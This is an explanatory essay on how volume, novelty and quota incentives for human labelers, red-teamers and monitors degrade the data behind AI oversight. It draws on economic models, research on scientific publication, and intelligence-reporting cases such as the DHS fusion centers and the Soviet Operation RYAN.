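# How collector incentives corrupt the human data that AI oversight depends on

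## Which human data does AI oversight use, and how are its collectors paid?

AI oversight means finding out how an AI system behaves, correcting bad behavior, and deciding whether to release the system. Much of this work depends on data that people are paid to produce by comparing a model's answers, trying to provoke it into misbehaving, and watching it in use. Anyone who does this is a collector. The party that pays for the data and relies on it is the principal, usually an AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A house buyer who hires a surveyor is also a principal. The buyer pays for a report on the roof because they can't judge roofs themselves, so they can't easily judge the report either.

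A principal can easily count finished ratings, logged hours or reported faults. It is much harder to check whether a rater read both answers to the end, or whether a reported fault would matter outside the test. Principals tend to pay for what is easy to count. The question for oversight is when rewarding the countable part of the work damages the part that matters.

### Labelers, red-teamers and human monitors

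Labelers supply most of the training material. They produce preference labels by judging which of two AI answers is better, and they write example answers for the AI to imitate. They also write rubrics, which are scoring guides that list what a good answer must contain. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) likens writing rubrics to designing the bar exam. One person may do several of these jobs. For example, *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes a recruiting email from the data company Mercor that offered generalists work writing prompts and reference answers and grading model output.

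Comparisons are popular because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, and telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the result against a ground truth, a correct answer that exists and can be known. There is no ground truth for whether a reply to a grieving user is warm enough. Developers therefore rely on preference labels most where the labels are hardest to check. Lambert adds that the chosen answer is only the better of those on the screen, and all of them may be wrong.

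Red-teamers try to make a system behave badly so that its developer can find faults before they do harm. They deliver attacks, which are prompts or longer sequences of moves that get a model to do something its developer forbids. They also write up what they tried, what the model did and how serious the result would be. A good write-up lets a stranger reproduce the fault. A red-teamer who finds nothing after a week of searching has also learned something, but a failed search is harder to deliver than an attack.

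Human monitors watch a system's actions or outputs and flag or stop those that look wrong. A monitor might approve or refuse an AI agent's action, such as deleting files or sending a payment, before the agent takes it, or might review conversations afterwards. Most of a monitor's correct decisions are probably to leave harmless things alone, and flagging something harmless is a false alarm.

Labelers can also act as monitors. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors rate answers to real ChatGPT conversations. Their instruction guide requires them to escalate any task that raises a potential safety concern.

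### From a rater's screen to a trained model

In the same project, a contractor creates preference labels by picking a task from a dashboard, reading the user's prompt, and summarizing what the user seems to want. Cox found that the contractor then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies.

Lambert describes the usual scales for comparing two replies, A and B. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale has no middle and so forces a choice. Suppose a rater marks A as slightly better. Developers commonly discard the strength of that judgment before training and record only that A was chosen and B rejected. The record is the same whether the rater thought for ten minutes or two seconds.

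The developer uses many such records to train a reward model, whose job is to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. A standard formula turns the difference between two scores into the predicted probability that a rater will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

With scores of 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is about 73%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make raters' actual choices more probable. Here the rater chose A, so the gap between the scores widens a little. A click on B would have narrowed the gap, and the adjustment would have been nearly three times as large because it grows with the prediction error. A careless click that contradicts a sound prediction therefore changes the model more than a careful click that agrees with it.

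In the last step, the main model answers many new prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, then makes high-scoring answers more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. People never read most of these answers, but through the reward model, a rater's choices influence replies to questions the rater never saw.

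Some developers train the main model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. A second model can also grade each answer against a rubric's criteria, and the grade serves as the reward. Example answers need no score because the model learns to imitate them.

Averaging can cancel out people's mistakes unless the mistakes share a direction. If forty people guess the number of coins in a jar, some will guess high and some low. These errors are random, so the average guess may be close to the truth. But if the jar has a hidden false bottom, almost everyone will guess too high, and asking four thousand people instead of forty won't correct this systematic error.

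Suppose each judgment is off by a shared bias *b* plus an independent random error of typical size *s*. The average of *n* judgments is then off by *b* plus a random error of about *s*/√*n*. Buying a hundred times as many judgments cuts the random error tenfold but doesn't change *b*. A tired rater who clicks at random adds mostly random error. Raters who all favor the longer answer, because length is quick to see, add bias, and the reward model learns to treat length as quality. Lambert lists a preference for wordy answers among the biases in preference data and warns that such biases pass easily into the final model.

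### How attacks and flags enter decisions

When a red-teamer finds a successful attack, the developer can pair it with the response the model should have given and add the pair to the training data, or use the attack to build a filter that catches similar requests. The developer also sets aside some attacks to test the next version.

The same finding can also affect the decision to release a model. Safety staff look at how often attacks succeeded and how much harm the successful ones could do. They may then delay the model, add a safeguard, limit who gets access, or go ahead. A low number of successful attacks is reassuring only if the red-teamers searched where the model was likely to fail, and the number alone doesn't show whether they did.

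A monitor's report first affects the individual case, for example by stopping an agent from sending a payment or having a specialist read a conversation. Over weeks, developers can learn from the reports how the system behaves in use, and can then retrain a model, tighten or loosen a safeguard, or withdraw a feature. They can also use flagged cases as training examples for automated monitors. A developer who sees few flags has a reason to supervise less, whether the system is behaving well or nobody is reading closely.

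### The supply chain in 2026

Developers mostly use data companies to collect data in bulk. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as "labor middlemen" that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to train models for firms such as OpenAI and Meta.

Lambert, writing from the buyer's side, describes contracts in which the developer and the data company agree on detailed instructions and the data arrives in weekly batches. A small contract of about $500,000 might run for six weeks. The developer expects to throw away a larger share of the early batches and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. Millions of dollars' worth of data probably never reaches a final model, which Lambert treats as a normal cost of the business. As of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an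 account of how its makers collected it, so outsiders can see little of this process.

The data company uses contractors to do the tasks and other contractors to check their work. According to internal documents obtained for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand people. Reviewers on these projects look, among other things, for contractors who used AI to do the task, which is grounds for dismissal. Because reviewers are also paid to produce judgments, the developer's assessment of its data quality depends on a second layer of people with their own incentives.

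The business has grown very quickly. Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts. In August the company was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is roughly $133 each, and fewer than one in a hundred members of the network had paid work on a given day.

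Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which draws on press coverage of a company financial document. The article also reports that about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors and that June revenue was running at $2 billion a year. Two-thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, so the figures from the two reports roughly agree. Another company, Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, has reached nearly $1 billion in gross annualized revenue from AI training, up from $550 million in January, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.

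Pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a running tally by the job board AITraining.jobs, covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. The typical advertised rate for US residents in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another.

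Those rates are offers, and what people take home can be very different. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, a union, reports a survey of 160 US data workers whose median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. The sample is small and the union has a stake in the subject, so $15 is a poor guide to the industry's average, but the survey does show that the lawyer's $400 rate is a poor guide too.

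### What each form of pay counts

Collectors work under a handful of arrangements, often several at once.

| Form of pay | What it counts | What it leaves uncounted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piece rate: a fixed sum per finished item | Items | Time and care spent on each |
| Hourly pay | Logged time | What the collector did with the time |
| Quota: a minimum number of items to keep the job or earn a bonus | Items, up to the minimum | Care, and any work beyond the minimum |
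| Bounty: a reward for a finding that qualifies | Qualifying findings | Searches that find nothing |
| Bonus: extra pay for reaching a target | Whatever the target measures, such as speed, volume or a reviewer's score | Everything outside the target |
| Continued access to work | Whatever the company looks at when it decides whom to keep | Often unclear to the collector |

Most of the advertised rates above are hourly, but an hourly rate can work like a piece rate if the company limits the paid time for each task. Many data workers receive an estimated time per task, and in the CWA survey, more than half of those who received one felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. If a company pays $30 an hour and won't pay for more than twenty minutes on a task, a worker earns at most $10 per task. Anyone who needs longer than that is effectively paid a piece rate, and if the company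 also drops people who overrun, they have a quota to meet as well.

Hourly pay also tends to stop when the tasks run out. About two-thirds of the workers CWA surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone on the median wage and hours who waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.80 for each hour at the computer, instead of $15. Workers on these terms can earn more by claiming tasks quickly when they appear.

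Continued access to projects may be the strongest reward for collectors, though it isn't part of their stated pay. According to an account featured by Longreads (2026), four platforms took on one screenwriter, Fowler, for seven different projects between February and April 2026 and abruptly dropped the writer from every one. For a collector in that position, the next project can easily be worth more than the pay for the current task. Whatever the collector believes will secure that project, whether speed, volume or agreement with the reviewer, is likely to shape the work more than the stated rate does.

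## Why does paying for volume or novelty lower the value of the data?

Management scholar Steven Kerr described the general problem in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). In one of his cases, an insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Patients who were paid too little complained, but few complained about being paid too much. The company also tracked how many claims its clerks paid within two days, so writing to a surgeon for clarification hurt their figures. The clerks had an informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out," which new hires soon learned.

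The clerks didn't need to be lazy or dishonest for this to happen. The company's measure of accuracy counted only underpayments, so the resulting errors all leaned toward paying too much. Kerr argued mostly from examples like this one and blamed, among other things, managers' attraction to simple, objective-looking standards.

### One hour of labeling

Suppose a labeler earns $0.50 per item for judging which of two answers is correct, and each answer is equally likely to be the correct one. The labeler can judge 15 items an hour carefully and get 90% right, or rush through 60 and get 70% right.

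Information theory offers a way to compare the two hours. Before seeing a label, the principal faces an even choice between two answers, which is one bit of uncertainty. A label of accuracy *p* leaves some of that uncertainty in place. The amount left is the entropy, H:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A label carries 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it, which is zero for a perfect label and one bit for a coin flip. If the items are all different and the errors are independent, the total for the hour is the sum of the bits from each label.

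| | Care | Haste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels per hour | 15 | 60 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Earnings per hour | $7.50 | $30 |
| Bits per label | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Bits per hour | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Price per bit | $0.94 | $4.21 |

The principal pays four times as much in total for hasty labels as it would for careful ones, and learns slightly less. It could buy several hasty labels for each item and take the majority, but reaching 90% accuracy this way takes nine people who err independently. Their labels cost $4.50, compared with $0.50 for one careful label.

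The hourly totals depend on the assumed accuracy. If haste gave 75% accuracy instead of 70%, the hasty hour would yield 11.3 bits, more than the careful one. A principal with plenty of money and few labelers might accept that. But each bit would still cost more than in careful work, at $2.65, because under a piece rate the principal pays the same for a less accurate label. The calculation also assumes that the principal knows how accurate the labels are. A principal that mistakes the hasty batch for careful work will trust it too much and do worse than these figures suggest.

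### What to pay when only part of the job is measurable

A principal can be wrong to pay anything for volume, even though volume is useful and easy to count. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where they wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output.

In the two-task version of their model, a worker divides effort between something the principal can measure, here volume (t₁), and something it can't, here care (t₂). The effort is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the principal and costs the worker C(t₁, t₂). The principal sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is a random measurement error with variance σ². It pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed sum and α is the piece rate. The worker raises volume until a little more of it would cost exactly α in extra effort. If the worker still puts some effort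 into both tasks, the best piece rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more volume, and B₂ is the value of a little more care. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how steeply the cost of effort rises for volume and for care, C₁₂ measures how much extra volume raises the cost of care, and *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk.

Counting labels is nearly error-free, so σ² is close to zero and the denominator is close to 1. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care the worker gives up for each extra unit of volume, so the best piece rate is the value of the extra volume minus the value of the care it displaces. If a unit of either is worth $1 and each unit of volume displaces half a unit of care, the best rate is $0.50. If care is worth $2 a unit, the best rate is zero, and above $2 it is negative, so the principal would want to pay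 less as the count rises. A more accurate count doesn't change these rates.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved a starker result about a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without it. An hour of work takes the builder the same effort whether it goes to punctuality or to detail. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then leads the builder to put all their effort into finishing on time. The best contract is therefore a flat wage, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

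The proof assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work without any incentive and will divide it as the homeowner asks. That is plausible for people who take some pride in their job, but much less so for an anonymous contractor who can log an hour and spend it watching television. A flat wage may buy neither volume nor care from such a contractor. So the model gives good reason to doubt piece rates when quality is hidden, but it doesn't show that hourly pay will fix the problem for every kind of collector.

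They also suggest splitting jobs, so that one worker does the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another does the unmeasurable tasks for a flat wage. A data company could do this by giving routine items and difficult ones to different people, but it can't separate speed from care within a single judgment.

George Baker, another economist, found a related problem in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In Baker's model the worker sees each situation before deciding how hard to work, and the principal doesn't. Let *v* be the value that extra effort adds in a given situation and *p* the amount it adds to the performance measure. If effort *e* costs the worker e²/2, the best rate of pay per unit of the measure is

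α = E[vp] / E[p²]

where E stands for the average over all situations. Imagine that half of a labeler's items are routine and half are hard. Effort on a routine item adds 2 to the measure and 1 to the value, and effort on a hard item does the reverse. The best rate is 0.8, compared with 1 for a measure that tracks value exactly. If effort on hard items adds nothing to the measure and effort on routine items adds nothing to the value, the best rate is zero. There is no measurement error in this example. The measure simply pays for effort on the wrong items, and a principal who compares only monthly totals could easily miss it.

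### The routes to damage

The most obvious problem is that labelers put in less effort, including by choosing which items to work on. Labelers who can skip tasks will tend to skip the long and confusing ones, which are often the cases where the developer most needs a human opinion.

Collectors can go further and invent a report without having looked. A labeler clicks without reading, or a red-teamer describes an attack that never worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. The scores then didn't measure what the students had learned. Random clicks contain no information, but they do more harm than an empty file would if the principal believes them.

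Collectors can also submit the same thing many times. Ten rewordings of one attack may count as ten successes, and checking the reports for accuracy won't reveal the problem, because all ten may be true. With labels, copying removes the independence that makes majority votes useful. If nine people label hastily but separately, and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. If eight of them copy the ninth, the majority is right only 70% of the time, but its unanimity makes it look far more reliable.

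Paying collectors per report lowers the level of suspicion at which they report a case. The extra reports are mostly doubtful cases they would otherwise have left out, and the principal has to spend time on each one. In a model of banks that report suspected money laundering, the economist Előd Takáts showed that over-reporting can make the reports useless.

When raters tell the developer what it expects to hear, the problem is harder to detect because the data looks better. Suppose a rater thinks answer A is better but knows that the reviewer usually favors longer answers, like B. If the reviewer's score decides who gets the next project, the rater has a good reason to choose B. Agreement between raters and reviewers then goes up, but the developer is paying raters to repeat its reviewers' opinions. The errors are also systematic, because raters and reviewers err in the same direction.

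### How careful workers disappear

Data can also get worse because careful workers leave, even if no individual changes how they work. In a pool of 50 careful and 50 hasty labelers with the speeds and accuracies given above, the hasty half produces four-fifths of the labels, so overall accuracy is 74%. The careful labelers earn $7.50 an hour, half the median wage in the CWA's survey of US data workers, so they have good reason to look for other work. Once they leave, accuracy falls to 70%, but output per worker rises from 37.5 labels an hour to 60, which a manager who looks only at productivity would see as an improvement.

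Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, studied the same process among scientists by simulating 100 laboratories that tested hypotheses, one in ten of which was true. More careful labs made fewer false discoveries but took longer over each study. Labs could always publish positive results on new hypotheses but never negative ones. In each round, an old lab closed and a new one opened, copying the methods of a productive lab with small random changes. Average effort fell steadily and false discoveries rose, even though no lab cheated or adjusted its methods to the rewards.

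A simplified version with two fixed types of lab shows why. A careful lab wrongly confirms 5% of the false hypotheses it tests, and a careless lab 20%. Both detect 80% of the true ones, but the careless lab starts a study in about 77% of rounds and the careful lab in about 63%. Leaving out repeat studies, a careful lab publishes about 8 new findings every 100 rounds, of which 5 are true, and a careless lab publishes about 20, of which 6 are true. The careless lab makes slightly more real discoveries, but its readers can't tell which of its findings are true.

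Smaldino and McElreath ran simulations in which half of all studies repeated earlier work, and the penalty for a failed repeat was 100 times what the original lab had gained from publishing. These checks slowed the decline in effort, but it still fell to its lowest level. Frequent checks could make careful labs better off on average, but a few careless labs escaped detection by luck and earned the highest scores. New labs mostly copied the top performers. A data company that keeps only its most productive contractors would have the same weakness, even with regular audits.

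They also looked for signs of this in real science. Across 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioral sciences, published between 1960 and 2011, the average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect if one existed. That chance did not improve over time, despite decades of advice to run larger studies. They consider this evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and note that scientific careers also depend on things other than the number of papers. The argument extends to data collectors only by analogy. Labs pass on their methods by training students, whereas a data company mostly shapes its workforce by choosing whom to keep. That could work faster, since contractors come and go within weeks, but it will favor haste only if the company's choices depend on output.

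### Why novelty is a different problem

Paying for novelty seems a sensible correction to paying for volume, because copies earn nothing and a surprising report, if true, is worth more than a predictable one. The principal gains 6.6 bits of information from learning that an event with a 1% chance has happened, compared with 0.15 bits for an event with a 90% chance.

However, surprising reports are also more often false. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, explained that the chance that a claim is true depends heavily on how many of the ideas under test were true to begin with. If that share is *b*, if a test detects true ideas with probability *W*, and if it wrongly confirms false ones with probability *f*, then

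P(true, given a positive result) = bW / (bW + (1 − b)f)

A decent test might detect 80% of true ideas and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. If the investigator is equally careful each time, a positive result is right 94% of the time when half the ideas tested are true, 64% when one in ten is true, and 14% when one in a hundred is. Paying for volume does much of its damage by making people less careful, but paying for novelty can fill a dataset with errors even if everyone works as carefully as before, because it selects claims that were unlikely to be true in the first place.

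Evidence from science fits this, though not decisively. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (2022) reports that, among published findings other researchers had tried to repeat, the more surprising ones held up less often, but one of the statistical tests in the analysis was inconclusive. A much larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), repeated 274 positive claims from 54 journals and got a significant result in the original direction for 151, or 55%. Most of the repeat studies were large enough to detect an effect of the original size almost every time, so their sample sizes don't explain the failures. The result can't show how much of the problem comes from pressure for novelty and how much from pressure for volume.

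Selection also exaggerates findings that are basically right. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* (Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli, 2008) compares journals to an auction for drilling rights. Each oil company estimates the size of the reserve, and the one with the highest estimate wins and usually overpays. The same could happen if ten red-teamers each gave an honest, unbiased estimate of how dangerous a fault is and the developer rewarded only the most alarming one. If their errors followed a bell curve, the winning estimate would on average be too high by about one and a half times the typical error.

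Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less than their estimate. To do the same, a principal has to know how many other estimates there were, but rewards for novelty tend to erase that information. Nobody is paid for confirming a known result or for searching and finding nothing, so these results don't get written up. Three successful attacks mean something very different after 30 attempts than after 3,000. Young and colleagues cite antidepressant trials, where almost all the positive results were published, while most of the negative ones either stayed unpublished or appeared in a form that made them look positive.

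Readers who treat published results as a fair sample will generally draw the wrong conclusions. According to *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* (2025), selective publication can occasionally serve even a naive reader better than full publication, but only under contrived conditions. There is still a case for some selection, since reading everything takes time and most null results are dull. A developer could avoid much of the problem with little effort by requiring a short log of every search, including those that found nothing, and reading the details only when a search finds something.

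### When paying for volume does no harm

Paying for volume works well when the task is easy enough that rushing barely reduces accuracy. If the labeler from the earlier example could judge 60 items an hour at 99% accuracy, the hour would yield 55 bits at $0.54 per bit. A slower hour of 15 perfect labels would yield 15 bits at $0.50 per bit. Almost any principal would prefer the faster hour. Sorting photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes is probably such a task.

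Paying for volume also works when the principal can see quality directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that factories that use piece rates often also monitor quality closely. They give a similar explanation for why contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctual completion while contracts for home remodeling rarely do. Commercial construction is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check quality.

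Paying by volume can be safe for harder tasks too, provided that errors are easy to catch and guessing doesn't pay. If a programmer earns a fee for each solution that passes a thorough set of tests, sloppy solutions earn nothing. But when a labeler chooses between two answers, a guess is right half the time. Even if the principal caught every wrong label and refused to pay for it, the hasty labeler would still earn $21 an hour and the careful one $6.75, so to discourage haste, a wrong label has to cost the labeler more than the lost fee. Comparing two replies to a grieving user meets none of these conditions, because it is hard to do well and has no ground truth.

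## What happened when intelligence services counted reports and asked for alarms?

Intelligence reporting meets none of those conditions either. An officer who hears that a stranger has been photographing a bridge can't tell whether it matters, and headquarters usually has nothing to check the report against. As the principal, headquarters can count reports on the day they arrive, but it may not learn for years whether they were any good. Intelligence failures also tend to lead to investigations, so outsiders know more about how these services rewarded their staff than about how most data companies reward theirs.

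### The fusion centers

In 2003, the US government began setting up fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies would pool information about possible terrorists. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized*, there were more than 70 by 2012, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could say only that they had cost the federal government between $289 million and $1.4 billion. DHS officials at the centers drafted intelligence reports from local information, and reviewers at headquarters decided which drafts to send to other agencies.

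In October 2012, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a two-year study of this work. Its investigators reviewed 610 reports from April 2009 through April 2010. Headquarters had cancelled 188 of them (31%) at the draft stage, and four officials had written 108 of those. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat and no case in which a fusion center had helped stop an active plot.

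The subcommittee also found that contract reports officers, who were hired to work on the reports, had daily quotas. The department did not evaluate its reporting staff on quality, so a useless report counted toward the quota as much as a good one.

Few readers seem to have needed these reports, since only 17% of the published ones drew any recorded use or response. That figure probably understates their value, because a police chief can act on a warning and never write back. It also depends on how well the department asked for feedback. In 2023 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the department's intelligence office was attaching questionnaires to its products but had not assessed whether the answers served their purpose. But even if twice as many reports were useful as the records show, about two-thirds would still not have been useful.

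Some of the reports would have been alarming if true but are hard to defend. One draft covered a Muslim community group's reading list because a US counterterrorism database had records on the people who wrote four of the ten books. A reviewer stopped it, noting that the First Amendment protects such writings unless they plan or advocate crime. In 2011, a center in Illinois published a report that a hacker in Russia had broken into a water utility's control system. In fact, a utility employee had logged in legitimately while on a family vacation, which a single phone call might have established.

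The subcommittee named other causes besides the quotas. New officials received only five days of training in reporting. Chains of command were split, which can leave the person who sees a run of bad drafts with no power over their author. Review was slow, so even a sound report could be out of date when it reached a reader. Any of these could produce useless reports without a quota. Incentives also don't easily explain why four people wrote 57% of the cancelled drafts, since equal pressure on everyone should have spread the bad drafts more evenly. A few weak or badly trained writers whom nobody corrected seem a better explanation for those 108 drafts, although the lack of any evaluation on quality helps explain why nobody corrected them.

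The department rejected the study. Its spokesman called the investigation "fundamentally flawed", and officials said investigators had worked from edited documents, which limited their ability to judge how useful the intelligence was. The department also complained that the data were limited and two to three years old (Washington Times, 2012). In a later statement, quoted in Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012), the department said the committee had refused to review relevant intelligence. Senator Coburn, speaking for the subcommittee, said officials had repeatedly hindered the investigation. Even the subcommittee's parent committee disowned the study and credited the centers with a significant role in many recent terrorism cases, according to Dansky's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark with Statement on DHS* (2012).

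The complaint about old data has some merit, because the department may have fixed part of the problem by 2012, but it doesn't change the finding about 2009 and 2010. The department's success stories were less convincing. Its secretary had said that a fusion center near Denver played the key role in the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The investigators found that the center had checked a few public databases and answered press inquiries. State troopers assigned to the center did important work, but they were also assigned to help the FBI and would have done the same work without the center.

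One defender, O'Reilly, told Government Executive that the centers had helped produce some 25,000 fully vetted reports of suspicious activity in a year. The vetting means that somebody checked the reports against a standard, which is worth something, but the figure is still a count of reports, not a measure of what anyone learned from them. Michael Downing, the head of counterterrorism at the Los Angeles police, offered a better defense. He told the Los Angeles Times that there was a lot of white noise but that "there are occasionally gold nuggets". If one report in a thousand prevents a bombing, collecting the other 999 may be justified. Downing mentioned investigations that had started with shared information but did not know whether any had led to a conviction.

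### The same office, ten years later

The department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis had trouble again in the summer of 2020, during protests in Portland, Oregon. Its open-source team, which searches social media and other public material, issued three reports on American journalists who had published leaked documents from the office. The department withdrew the reports, and five of its lawyers interviewed about 80 employees to find out what had gone wrong. Their review, DHS (2021), describes a team that had a quota and orders to look for alarms.

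The team had once been small, and its members had covered particular subjects they knew well. That changed in 2017 and 2018, when protests against the immigration enforcement agency ICE coincided with a rise in threats against its staff. Managers told the team to find any and all threats to ICE personnel, and later moved it to round-the-clock shifts devoted to threats. The team produced more reports, but they became less useful, as measured by how often analysts drew on them in finished intelligence, the assessments that go to decision makers.

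This is better evidence than the fusion centers provide, because the review compares output with use before and after managers changed what they asked for. It fits the previous section's account of novelty, since a team that searches only for threats will find more things that look like threats. But the team also lost experienced people and grew quickly in the same period, so we can't blame the change of focus alone.

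The lawyers recommended that managers reconsider the quotas, which they said encouraged staff to over-report or to apply "collection requirements" that did not fit. A collection requirement is a listed gap in knowledge, and every report has to address one. Someone one report short at the end of a shift can take whatever turned up and look for a requirement that roughly covers it. To prevent this, the lawyers proposed that staff write a plan before each search, stating what they needed to find out and how.

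Excess reports also delayed the others. Only two senior officers could release reports, and both also had staff to supervise. Suppose they could clear ten reports a day and the team filed twelve. After 100 working days, 200 reports would be waiting, and a new one would take 20 working days to reach the front of the line. A warning about a protest next weekend would come too late to be useful. At the time of the review, the real backlog was so long that many reports would never be released. Quality control had slipped, and many team members no longer knew why they were collecting information.

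As with the fusion centers, there were many other causes. The team had no formal training program, and when it expanded, according to DHS, untrained staff trained other untrained staff, many of them remotely because of the pandemic. Managers discouraged staff from asking the office's lawyers for advice. When the lawyers wrote a memo narrowing what counted as a reportable threat, managers told staff that it allowed them to carry on as before.

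The department's inspector general looked at the same team in 2021 and emphasized different causes. DHS OIG's *The Office of Intelligence and Analysis Needs to Improve Its Open Source* (2022) attributes the problems to thin guidance, weak controls and training, and an outdated software system. Some staff could not easily tell whether what they had found was important enough to report. People in that position might over-report even without a quota, because leaving out a real threat would be much worse than including a false one.

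Nobody changed the quota alone, so there is no way to measure its share of the damage. After Portland, the team went back to spending about 80% of its effort on regular subjects and 20% on threats, but the office was also improving its training. The causes probably also made each other worse. A quota does more harm when staff don't know what a good report looks like, and when two tired reviewers are the only people who can stop a bad one.

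### Operation RYAN

The Soviet Union ran a larger and more dangerous search for alarms. In May 1981, its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, addressed a closed meeting of KGB officers. Andropov told them that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and that the KGB and military intelligence would together look for the signs. The operation was called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. According to *A Cold War Conundrum*, a study published by the CIA (Fischer, 1997), KGB stations abroad received their first requirements in November 1981. In January 1982 they were told to give RYAN a high priority in their annual work plans, and in March the officer in charge of the requirements moved to Washington to oversee collection there.

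The KGB's headquarters, the Center, wanted observable indicators. Oleg Gordievsky, an officer in the London residency who was secretly working for the British, later published its instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew in *Instructions from the Center* (1991). The Center told officers in London to watch how many windows stayed lit at night in government buildings and how many cars stood outside. It also told them to find out where officials would go in an evacuation, and whether church leaders and bankers were receiving advance warning. It wanted information on blood donation too, including any rise in the price paid to donors, apparently unaware that British donors were not paid.

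Watching for lit windows is reasonable, since a government preparing for war would work late. But governments also work late on budgets, so the indicator is useful only to someone who knows how often the lights are on in normal times. Suppose officers would see unusual late-night activity in 90% of the weeks before an attack and 60% of ordinary weeks. One sighting would then multiply the odds of an attack by 1.5, and ten independent signs of that strength would multiply them by about 58. But if a single budget crisis keeps ten ministries open late, the ten sightings together are no stronger evidence than one. An officer who reports each sighting separately gives headquarters the impression that there are ten independent signs.

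The story that officers sent warnings they didn't believe comes mainly from Gordievsky. In *KGB: The Inside Story*, also written with Andrew, he recalls that colleagues in London saw no real prospect of a Western first strike but reported the alarming things the Center had asked about, because nobody wanted to tell headquarters that its premise was wrong. The reports alarmed the Center, which asked for more. In this account, the officers' reward was good standing with superiors who had announced the answer in advance, not payment per report. Similarly, a rater may side with a reviewer who decides on the next project.

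Gordievsky was in a good position to know this. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), describes him as a former second in command of the London residency. The published instructions support the account of what the Center demanded, but the account of what officers privately thought rests mostly on the memory of a man who had changed sides. Gordievsky also saw the operation from London and, as Fischer notes, claimed no firsthand knowledge of why the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's ruling committee, had ordered it.

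There is some evidence that the reports reached the Soviet leadership. Yuri Shvets, who served in the KGB's Washington residency, wrote that information from RYAN went into the Politburo's daily briefing books, and that the program took an inordinate amount of time. Counting cars kept officers from other work, even where nobody took the results seriously.

### How much did the reports frighten Moscow?

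The advisory board, which had access to secret intelligence, read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. It concluded that Soviet leaders had really come to believe an American first strike was increasingly likely, perhaps under cover of a military exercise. Fischer reached a similar view from public sources. Both rejected the theory that the Soviet alarm was just propaganda to stop the United States from deploying new missiles.

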